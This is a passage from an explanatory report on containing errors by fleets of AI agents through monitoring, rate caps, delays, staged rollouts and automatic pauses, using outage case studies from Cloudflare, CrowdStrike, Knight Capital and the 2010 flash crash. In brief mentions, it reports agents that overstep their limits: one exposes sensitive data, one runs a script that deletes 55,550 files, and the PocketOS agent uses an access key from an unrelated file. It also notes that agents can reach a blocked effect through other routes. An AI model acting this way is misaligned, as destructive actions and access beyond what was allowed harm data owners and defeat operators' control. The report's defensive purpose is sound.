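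Partnership on AI's report says the need for failure detection depends on three factors: how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure. The report cites safety-critical industries as evidence that detecting failures can reduce harm. It also acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated system may miss critical failures or send people more alerts than they can handle.

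Detecting a mistake during the run can't undo an action that is irreversible as soon as it happens, so the report recommends some controls before the agent acts. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a March 2026 incident in which an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. A faster alarm would have shortened the exposure, but it could not have reversed the disclosure of data people had already seen.

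Srikumar, who also worked on the 2025 report, and Nguyen argue that mature tools for monitoring agents at scale still don't exist. They recommend monitoring the riskiest work most closely. Suppose 5% of the example fleet's changes are emails to customers, or 600 an hour, and 1% of those are wrong. A reviewer who samples all changes equally reads only three emails an hour and takes an average of about 33 hours to catch a wrong one. By then the fleet has sent about 200 wrong emails. If the reviewer reads only emails, the average falls to 100 minutes, in which the fleet sends about 10 wrong emails, but nobody reads the other 11,400 changes made each hour.

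A light automatic check on everything can reduce the computation that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic did this with classifiers that look for forbidden content in conversations. A light check covers all the traffic, and a second check that uses more computation examines only the small share that the first one flags. This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

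The same arrangement makes a human reviewer more productive. Suppose a light check flags 120 of the fleet's changes an hour, and half of those are wrong. A reviewer who reads 60 of the flagged changes finds about 30 errors an hour, compared with 0.6 in a random sample of 60. However, the light check has flagged only half of the fleet's 120 wrong changes. A reviewer who reads only flagged changes will miss the other half, so some of the 60 checks should still go to changes picked at random. A reviewer who faces an endless queue may also tire and start approving changes without reading them.

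### Whether faster work is worse work

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who produce more with AI than they can review produce worse work. They studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

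| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week or two after submitting AI-written code, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. The extra fixes therefore probably reflect how busy the developers were.

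These results are good evidence against the claim that speed must cause an immediate collapse in quality. The company may have kept quality up through better models, automated review or reviewers who concentrated on the riskiest changes, and the study can't separate their effects. The setting was also unusually favourable, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Even the company's doubled output is far below that of a fleet in which each instance makes 60 changes an hour.

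But the revert figures include only errors that someone noticed and chose to undo. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer of its faults. Suppose the share of changes with a serious error rises by half, while the share of those errors that people notice falls by a third. Since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, the share of changes reverted stays the same. He and colleagues accept that reverts and bug fixes can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

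Rapid growth in output can also lower the revert share. The share divides this month's reverts by this month's output, but most of those reverts undo changes from earlier months, when output was lower.

Even if the error rate hasn't changed, 3.1 times the output leaves 3.1 times as many wrong changes to repair, so R still grows.

An operator who wants to know whether speed has lowered quality needs a measure that doesn't depend on how many mistakes people notice. One way is to draw a few hundred changes at random from before and after the speed-up, hide their dates, and have the same reviewers examine both groups with the same care. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% wrong with 80% probability requires about 2,300 changes in each group, which is about 77 hours of reading in total at a minute per change.

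## Slowing agents down with limits, delays and staged rollout

One reviewer can't keep up with 12,000 changes an hour, but an operator can limit how many errors build up before the reviewer finds one. Four common ways to do this are a cap on actions per hour, a cap on total effect, a delay before actions take effect, and a staged rollout, in which a few instances get a new instruction or model before the rest. The table applies them to the example fleet when a mistake continues for six hours and each change can be undone for four hours.

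| Method | What it changes | Wrong changes that took effect | Already permanent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 720 | 240 | None |
| Half speed | Changes per instance (r) | 360 | 120 | Half of the output |
| Cap on total effect | The maximum damage | At most what the cap allows | At most what the cap allows | Good work also stops at the cap |
| One-hour delay | Time to cancel an action | 600 | 120 | Every change arrives an hour late |
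| Rollout to two instances first | Number of instances (N) | About 7 | About 2 | Improvements reach the other 198 late |

The last row applies only to faults that the new instruction or model introduces, because a staged rollout does nothing about a mistake the whole fleet is already making.

### Caps on speed and on total effect

If the fleet runs at half speed, the reviewer still takes 100 minutes on average to find the first wrong change, but by then the fleet has made 100 wrong changes instead of 200.

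One reviewer could read every change only if the operator cut the fleet to 60 changes an hour, the output of a single instance. Capping one risky kind of action reduces output far less. If 600 of the hourly changes are emails to customers, a cap of 60 emails an hour removes only 4.5% of the fleet's output and lets the reviewer read every email, or even approve each one before it goes out.

The cap has to count changes to the data, because a single command can make many of them. In the 103-second deletion described earlier, the agent ran a script that deleted 55,550 files. A cap on the agent's commands would have counted the script as one action, but a cap on deletions in the file system could have stopped it after the first hundred files.

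A cap on total effect limits, for example, how much money a fleet of agents can refund or how many records it can delete in a day. Suppose a fleet normally refunds about £2,000 a day and has never refunded more than £4,000 in a day. With a daily cap of £5,000, a fault that refunds every customer can't cost more than £5,000 that day, even if nobody notices it. The cap must apply to the fleet as a whole, because 200 instances with a limit of £500 each could spend £100,000. The cap wouldn't stop a fault that doubles every refund on an ordinary day, because the total would only reach about £4,000.

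A cap of this kind would have helped in an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic job that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses when customers asked. Because of a bug, the job requested a list of all customers' blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them one after another. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes, making the services that used them unreachable.

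The job withdrew an average of 22 blocks a minute, so a cap of 100 removals a day would have stopped it in less than five minutes. Engineers began to respond 17 minutes after the first withdrawal and took another 33 minutes to find the job and shut it down. If the job ran at a steady rate, it withdrew about two-thirds of the blocks in those 33 minutes. Cloudflare now plans to automatically pause changes that happen "too fast or too broadly".

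### Delaying an action

A delay holds an agent's action in a queue before it takes effect, so someone can cancel it first. Cancelling is the easiest kind of undo because nobody outside has seen the action yet. A delay of d changes the test to D + R < W + d, where D is measured from when the first wrong action enters the queue.

The extra time helps only if someone checks the queue. Suppose the only people who could notice a wrong address are the customers whose parcels don't arrive. A one-hour delay then postpones both the failed deliveries and the complaints by an hour, so D grows by as much as the window does.

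A one-hour delay on all of the example fleet's work would keep 12,000 changes waiting at any moment. An agent that needs the result of one change before it can make the next would have to wait an hour each time, so a task with five such steps would take five hours longer. Delays therefore suit actions that end a piece of work, such as sending an email, paying a bill or erasing old data.

A delay also has to cover every way of taking the action. Railway's 48-hour delay didn't protect PocketOS because it applied to the website but not the API. According to Abdelwahab, customers' automated scripts had relied on the API to carry out each command at once. Operators adding a delay should therefore check which programs depend on an immediate result.

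### Trying a new instruction on two instances

Suppose an operator gives a new instruction to two of the 200 instances, and the reviewer reads only their work. The two instances make 120 changes an hour, and the reviewer sees half of them. If the instruction makes 1% of changes wrong, the reviewer still takes 100 minutes on average to catch the first error, because the reading speed and the error rate haven't changed. But by then the two instances have made only two wrong changes, compared with 200 if all the instances had received the instruction.

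The operator then has to decide how long to wait before giving the instruction to more instances. A wait of 100 minutes, the average, would often be too short for the reviewer to catch an error. The chance of catching at least one error in n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 1 − 0.995ⁿ if the reviewer recognises only half of the errors.

| Waiting period | Changes checked | Chance of catching the fault | Chance if the reviewer recognises half | Wrong changes made by the two instances |
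|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 40 min | 100 | 63% | 39% | 2 |
| 5 h | 300 | 95% | 78% | 6 |
| 7 h 40 min | 460 | 99% | 90% | About 9 |
| 15 h 20 min | 920 | Over 99.9% | 99% | About 18 |

An operator who waited for the average time would therefore pass more than a third of such faults on to the next stage, even with a perfect reviewer. The same applies when alarms or customers find the faults. In the earlier lognormal example, waiting for the mean detection time of 31 minutes would miss about 23% of faults. To miss only 1%, the operator would have to wait 5 hours 28 minutes.

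After five hours, the earliest wrong changes made by the two instances may already be permanent, because changes can only be undone within four hours. This is usually acceptable, since only one or two wrong changes are likely to have become permanent.

The table also applies only if errors are rare under the old instruction. If they aren't, one error is no evidence against the new instruction, and the reviewer has to compare error rates between a group using the old instruction and a group using the new one. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 checks in each group (see the previous section). Both groups should do the same kind of work on the same days, so that a difficult batch of orders isn't mistaken for a bad instruction.

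A larger second stage, say 20 instances, helps an automatic check that covers every change, but not a reviewer who can read only 60 changes an hour. If a fault affects one change in 1,000, the first error appears after an average of about 8 hours 20 minutes with two instances and 50 minutes with 20.

Waiting does harm when the new instruction is better than the old one. Suppose instances on the old instruction get 1% of changes wrong and the new one fixes this. If the new one runs on two instances for five hours and then on 20 for another five, the instances still on the old one make about 1,130 wrong changes before they all have the fix. In an emergency, stopping the fleet or going back to an earlier version that worked is usually better than rushing out a new one.

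### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers, crashed Windows machines around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

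Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others needed repair by hand. Some kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave their owners a manual workaround. It took until 29 July, ten days after the release, for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be online again.

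CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for new versions of the Falcon program. Its own staff got each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file belonged to a second kind of update, which tells the program what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent these files out quickly to keep up with new attacks, using automatic checks but not a staged rollout.

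CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the checks failed. The file contained rules with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. The automatic check had passed the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

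A staged rollout would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because the file caused obvious crashes soon after it arrived. Even if CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, a first stage of 1% would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced stages for these files too, with a waiting period after each.

### Settings that skip the stages

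Cloudflare had a similar gap in November 2025. It released new software in stages, but changes to settings reached its servers worldwide within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that this speed let the company respond to attackers, but concludes that it is rarely necessary.

The outage began with a change to database permissions that engineers were rolling out gradually. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change made a database query return duplicate rows. Every five minutes, a program used this query to build a settings file for detecting bots and sent it to every machine in the network. The duplicates pushed the file over a size limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic failed.

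An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers didn't deploy a correct file until 14:30. At first only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack. If the settings file had gone to a few machines first, trouble on those machines alone would have pointed to the file. A staged rollout can therefore help engineers decide what to do sooner, as well as limit the damage.

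Less than three weeks later, before Cloudflare had finished correcting this, it happened again. Engineers were introducing one change in stages when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off, but they made that change through a system that updates every server at once. This triggered an old bug, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

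For a fleet of agents, the equivalents of these settings are the shared instructions, price lists, tool descriptions and stored memories. An operator who tests a new model for a week but edits the shared instructions live leaves the same gap in testing.

Instructions can also cause harm that takes much longer to notice than a crash does. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse for some users in March and April 2026.

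| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic had tested the instruction about shorter messages for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. The changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like inconsistent quality, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. It now promises longer waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable.

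Detecting a small decline takes a large sample. If a new instruction lowers the share of correct changes from 80% to 77%, an operator needs about 2,900 changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A five-hour trial with two instances yields only 600 changes, so the operator would have to run the trial longer or include more instances.

### Faults that a small trial can't reveal

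A trial can reveal a fault only if something triggers it during the trial. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 values was already in the version of Falcon it released in stages in February 2024. That release went smoothly, and so did the four sets of rules that followed in March and April, because none of them needed the 21st value.

Google Cloud had the same problem in June 2025. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers had introduced new code region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the code everywhere.

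Waiting longer before expanding a rollout is a slow way to find faults triggered by rare inputs. If a fault affects one change in 10,000, two instances would have to run for about 250 hours to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. It is faster to collect unusual cases, such as addresses without a street name, and test the agents on them. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value instead of a wildcard.

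A trial that ends too early will miss faults that depend on the date. For example, a trial from Tuesday to Thursday can't show how agents handle invoices at the end of the month. Other faults appear only under load. If a new instruction adds one address lookup per change for each instance, two instances add 120 lookups an hour, but 200 add 12,000, which may be more than the address service can handle.

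An expiry date and heavy load both contributed to an outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, on 30 September 2026. Azure (2026) explains that engineers had temporarily paused updates to a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to the cloud. The updates were meant to roll out gradually, but when the pause expired, many resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from a service that an earlier change had slowed down, and the surge of requests overwhelmed it.

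A faulty health check made the outage worse. The update system marked a gateway as healthy before it had loaded its settings, then restarted the gateway's backup. Some customers temporarily lost both. With agents too, a rollout should move to the next stage only after the instances have completed work correctly, since an instance can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

Finally, a trial doesn't stop a fault from spreading through something that all stages share. If the two trial instances write wrong addresses into the customer database, the other 198 will read them, as when Cloudflare's partly changed database supplied bad files to the whole network. The trial instances need their own copy of any data they change, or at least their changes need to be checked before other instances use them.

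### Whether slowness itself protects

Some developers think the pace of agents is the problem. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues that people's slowness limits the damage they do. A person can't write 20,000 lines of code in a few hours, which limits how many errors they can add in a day. When the errors become painful enough, someone usually fixes them. With many agents working at once, small, harmless flaws build up faster than anyone notices.

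Zechner also describes how these flaws make each other worse. An agent sees only part of a program, so it may write a function that already exists elsewhere. The duplicate makes the program larger, so the next agent has a harder time finding what already exists. Zechner recommends limiting the code agents produce each day to what people can review, and writing the most important parts of the design by hand. He admits that his evidence that software is getting worse is anecdotal.

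*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) also warns that reviewers can no longer keep up. They roughly could when writing code took more effort than reviewing it. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting.

Lopopolo (2026) takes the opposite view in *Harness engineering*, arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". *Harness engineering* describes a software project at OpenAI in which three engineers, later seven, directed agents that wrote all the code, producing about a million lines and 1,500 pull requests in five months. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to.

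The team could correct mistakes easily because it had built many checks. Programs enforced rules about how parts of the code could depend on each other. Agents tested each change in a separate copy of the application and reviewed one another's work. At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand, but it couldn't keep up. It then wrote down its standards and had agents regularly search for violations, so they could fix bad patterns within a day.

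This is weaker evidence for speed than it may seem. OpenAI sells the agents the team used, and Lopopolo gives no error rates and no comparison with a slower team. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users, so mistakes were unlikely to do lasting harm. The pace was also modest, at about ten pull requests a day. Lopopolo warns that the results may not apply to other projects without similar investment, and says nobody knows yet how such code will hold up over years.

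Both arguments can be right, depending on the fault. Suppose someone has to make 12,000 changes, and 1% go wrong whoever makes them. The example fleet finishes in an hour, and an automatic check stops 95% of the errors before they take effect, so six get through. An employee with no check takes 200 hours and lets all 120 errors through, so the slower work does more harm.

Now suppose an outdated tax rate makes every change wrong, and the check uses the same rate. The fleet makes 12,000 wrong changes in an hour. The employee makes 480 in an eight-hour day, and a customer may well complain before the next morning. Because the check can't catch the error, only the employee's slower pace limits the damage.

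Lopopolo's approach therefore suits work where automatic checks catch the likely faults and mistakes are easy to correct. Zechner's limits make more sense where errors build on one another, can't be undone, or need a person to notice them. One fleet of agents can need both, such as no speed limit on drafts and a strict one on payments.

Cloudflare's February 2026 outage shows that safety depends on more than whether a person or a machine does the work. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. Staff had been removing address blocks by hand, which Cloudflare considered risky, and a new automated job was supposed to be safer. The job removed 1,100 blocks in 50 minutes, which an employee handling one request at a time would hardly have done. But it worked through the list gradually,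 which left engineers time to save the other three-quarters.

Cloudflare kept automating and released more of its changes in stages. By May 2026, most changes to its settings went out gradually, with automatic checks and an automatic return to the previous version if something went wrong. In one service, according to Cloudflare, free customers get changes first and the most critical customers get them more slowly. Each change took longer to reach everyone, but engineers didn't have to make fewer changes, because a new rollout could begin before the last had finished. That service started more than 50 rollouts in a single week.

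## Stopping automatically: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Limits and staged rollouts keep a mistake small, but they don't stop it. An automatic pause, also called a circuit breaker, halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. Stock and futures exchanges have used them since the 1980s, so trading offers the longest record of how they work and fail. On 6 May 2010, prices in one American market recovered after a five-second pause while prices in another kept collapsing. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital had no automatic pause on a faulty program and lost more than $460 million.

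### The flash crash by the clock

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on one electronic exchange, owned by CME Group in Chicago.

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock-market regulator (SEC) completed in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces much of its timeline, and CME Group gives times for individual stocks. All times in the table are p.m., New York time.

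| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment firm's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast trading firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, for a net purchase of about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain; the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices stabilise and then rise |
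| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slows trading in Procter & Gamble |
| 2:46:10 | The NYSE slows trading in Accenture |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 on another trading venue |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). No economic news explained the fall.

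CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini when waiting orders would push the price more than six index points at once. During the five-second pause in the flash crash, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price. Five seconds is a long time for programs that trade in milliseconds, and buyers returned. Without the pause, the next large sale would have found almost no buyers, because the remaining buy orders were less than 1% of the morning's level. Still, one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

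The pause didn't protect individual stocks, which trade on many venues at once. When the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, sell orders went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. The two stocks hit their lows 83 and 104 seconds later. This account of the rerouting comes from CME Group, which had an interest in directing attention away from its own futures market. Its third example, 3M, is weaker because the shares hit their low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in them.

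Trading firms' own automatic pauses were another cause. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech she gave as head of the SEC, Schapiro (2010) said many firms had programmed their systems to withdraw when prices moved abnormally. This protected each firm, but when many withdrew together, some stocks had no real buyers left. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices such as one cent, which firms had entered only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price.

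An operator could create the same problem by letting each AI agent instance pause itself. Suppose some instances create orders and others remove duplicates. If the instances that remove duplicates have more sensitive alarms, they stop first and duplicates accumulate.

### Why the selling accelerated

The investment firm wanted to protect its shares against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This target was less cautious than it may look, because the number of trades is a poor measure of how many contracts people want to keep.

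Fast trading firms bought contracts from the program and soon resold them, often to each other. Every resale added to the trading volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose. Under the 9% rule, the program would respond to the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds by selling another 2,430, even though the fast firms had added only about 200 contracts to their holdings.

A limit on agents can have the same flaw. If an operator caps deletions at 5% of all changes, a fault that makes the agents produce ten times as many changes also allows ten times as many deletions. A fixed limit on deletions per minute stays the same however many changes the agents make.

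Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the program explains. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and most of the rest afterwards, while prices were rising, so its sales alone weren't enough to push prices down. Buyers had already become scarce during a volatile day, which also contributed to the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the fast firms had behaved unusually. They used every E-mini trade from 6 May and the three days before to identify the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. The second-by-second relation between these accounts' purchases and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. However, they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices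 fell sharply.

The study shows how holdings and prices moved together, but it can't establish what caused what. The official account drew on an early version of the study, so the two aren't independent. Still, the study suggests that an alarm looking for unusual behaviour by one trader could have missed the danger among the fast firms. A fleet of AI agents needs a measure of its combined effect as well as checks on each agent.

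In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with "spoofing", which here meant placing large sell orders to push the price down and intending to cancel them before anyone could accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash, but his plea did not settle how much they mattered. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that he caused the crash and put more weight on market conditions and the large sale.

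### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share, according to *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011).

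This was possible because the exchanges had a full record of the trades and the authority to cancel them. But people with similar losses could fall on different sides of the threshold. If a share cost $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 got it back, while one who sold it at $17 lost $23. According to the SEC, more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds temporarily lost over half of their 2:00 price, so losses just short of the threshold were a real possibility. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

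Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls below a chosen level. These orders normally limit losses, but in the crash they sold shares at prices that lasted only minutes. Schapiro estimated that more than $2 billion of these orders were triggered in the half hour from 2:30. If each sold at 10% below that day's closing price, the investors lost over $200 million, and the exchanges would not have cancelled any of those trades.

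Marketplace (2010) interviewed one such investor, who lost thousands of dollars and thought the exchanges should have cancelled every trade in the period. That would have caused other traders to lose money. Suppose a trader bought a share at $20 during the period and resold it at $35 ten minutes later, after the period had ended. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would owe someone a share and have to buy one at the current price.

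The exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold only after seeing the damage. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal, the process was unclear to traders and added to the confusion. The exchanges then proposed more objective rules. An operator of agents should likewise decide in advance which changes to reverse after a failure, so that customers and partners know what to expect.

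### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's program for sending orders to the exchanges failed. The program split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the full amount.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without testing Power Peg again, so Power Peg would keep sending orders without end if anything switched it on.

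The new code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg. The staged installation didn't reveal the conflict, probably because no live orders carried the marker until 1 August. That morning, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

| Time on 1 August | What happened | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acted on them | Missed chance to detect the fault before any harm |
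| About 9:30 | The market opened, and senior staff saw large positions building up | Detection, with little delay |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading | Diagnosis |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped sending the orders | Stopping |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of this kind, so sending more of them would hardly have helped. For a message to work as an alarm, the operator has to assign someone to respond to it.

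Staff spent most of D diagnosing the problem. The SEC's order doesn't give times for the individual repair attempts, so they may have spent some of the 45 minutes carrying out the stop. Staff had seen the symptom at the opening, so a faster alarm would have saved little time.

In those 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executed trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the rules introduced after the flash crash allowed cancellations only for large price moves.

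Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent orders. The screen that showed the positions couldn't stop orders either. It raised no alarms, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit of $2 million would have tripped in less than a second. A limit of $100 million would have tripped after about 41 seconds. Because the account also held other kinds of position, a $2 million limit might have stopped trading on ordinary days. Connecting either limit to the orders matters far more than which of the two is chosen.

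In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those servers now started Power Peg too. Returning to an earlier version in an emergency, as favoured in the previous section, works only if that version still handles the data it receives correctly. For example, if an operator restores last week's agent instructions, the agent may misread a tool's field whose meaning has since changed.

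Knight had received a different kind of warning in October 2011. Staff left test data in a system after a weekend exercise, and the system used it for real trading on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send wrong orders without anything stopping them. SEC (2013) lists this narrow response among the failures behind the $12 million penalty Knight agreed to pay.

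### When to halt before diagnosing

The SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, the people on duty had to decide, as losses grew, whether a problem they couldn't explain justified stopping the company's business.

An operator can do most of this calculation in advance. Let q be the probability that the problem is real, H the harm per minute if it is real and the fleet keeps running, and C the cost per minute of halting. Halting is worthwhile if

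q × H > C.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran. If disconnecting it had cost, hypothetically, $100,000 a minute in lost business, halting would have been right even with a 1% chance that the positions were a mistake. If the losses had built up at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

For agents, H should include the cost of repairs and of changes that become permanent. Suppose halting a fleet costs £50 a minute. If a fault in its payments would cost £1,000 a minute, staff should halt it when they think the chance of a fault is above 5%. If the fleet writes internal drafts and a fault would cost £20 a minute to correct, it is cheaper to let the fleet run while someone looks for the cause, even if the fault is certain.

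C can be much higher when others depend on the agents' work. For example, if agents pass urgent calls to hospital staff, stopping them may do more harm than the fault. No one can safely halt such a fleet until a replacement is ready, such as people to take over the calls.

Neither estimate has to be precise. The operator can turn them into a short instruction, such as "if payments exceed approvals and nobody can explain it within two minutes, stop all payments". The person on duty then doesn't need to understand the fault or ask a manager before acting.

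### Choosing what trips the pause

It is usually best to measure something close to the harm. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the fault even to someone who didn't know about Power Peg. The table gives similar suggested settings for the example fleet, with invented limits.

| Action | Quantity that trips the pause | Limit | What stops |
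|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting records | Deletions by the whole fleet in any 60 seconds | 30 | All deletions |
| Paying refunds | Refunds paid minus refunds approved | £100 | All payments |
| Emailing customers | Emails that result from one task | 3 | All emails to customers |

If the fleet normally deletes ten records a minute at random times, a limit of 20 a minute would trip by chance about five times a day, and a limit of 30 about once in seven or eight years. Real work comes in bursts, so an operator should test a proposed limit on several months of past activity. If normal work often triggers the pause, staff will get used to restarting the fleet without checking why it stopped.

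How often the program reads the counter also matters. If it does so only once a minute, a script as fast as the one in the 103-second deletion could remove 32,000 files before the pause begins.

None of these limits would detect wrong addresses saved at the normal rate, so for that kind of mistake the pause can't start until a sample check or a comparison of records finds an error.

### How long a pause should last, and where it applies

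A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini because other traders' programs could use the time to place orders. When a fleet of agents pauses, nothing improves unless someone investigates or the cause goes away by itself. A brief pause that ends automatically suits temporary problems, such as an overloaded address service. After a suspicious deletion or payment, the fleet should stay stopped until a person releases it.

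The operator has to plan for the work that builds up during a pause. If new work keeps arriving at the usual pace, 6,000 changes will be waiting after half an hour. Releasing them all at once could overload other systems, as happened when many delayed updates resumed together at Azure in September 2026. It is safer to restart two instances, check their work, and then add the rest in stages.

Anyone who works with the fleet should be able to stop it, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. They should record what has changed since the pause began, because if nothing has, the mistake will probably continue. It also helps if the person who decides whether to restart isn't judged on how much work the fleet completes that day.

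A pause has to cover every route to the same effect. When the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, trading continued elsewhere. Agents can also find other routes, as the PocketOS agent did when it used an access key from an unrelated file. If an operator disables only a deletion tool, an agent may delete the same records with a general database command. Blocking deletions in the database itself, or withdrawing the access keys, closes all of these routes.

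### Half-finished work and missed stop commands

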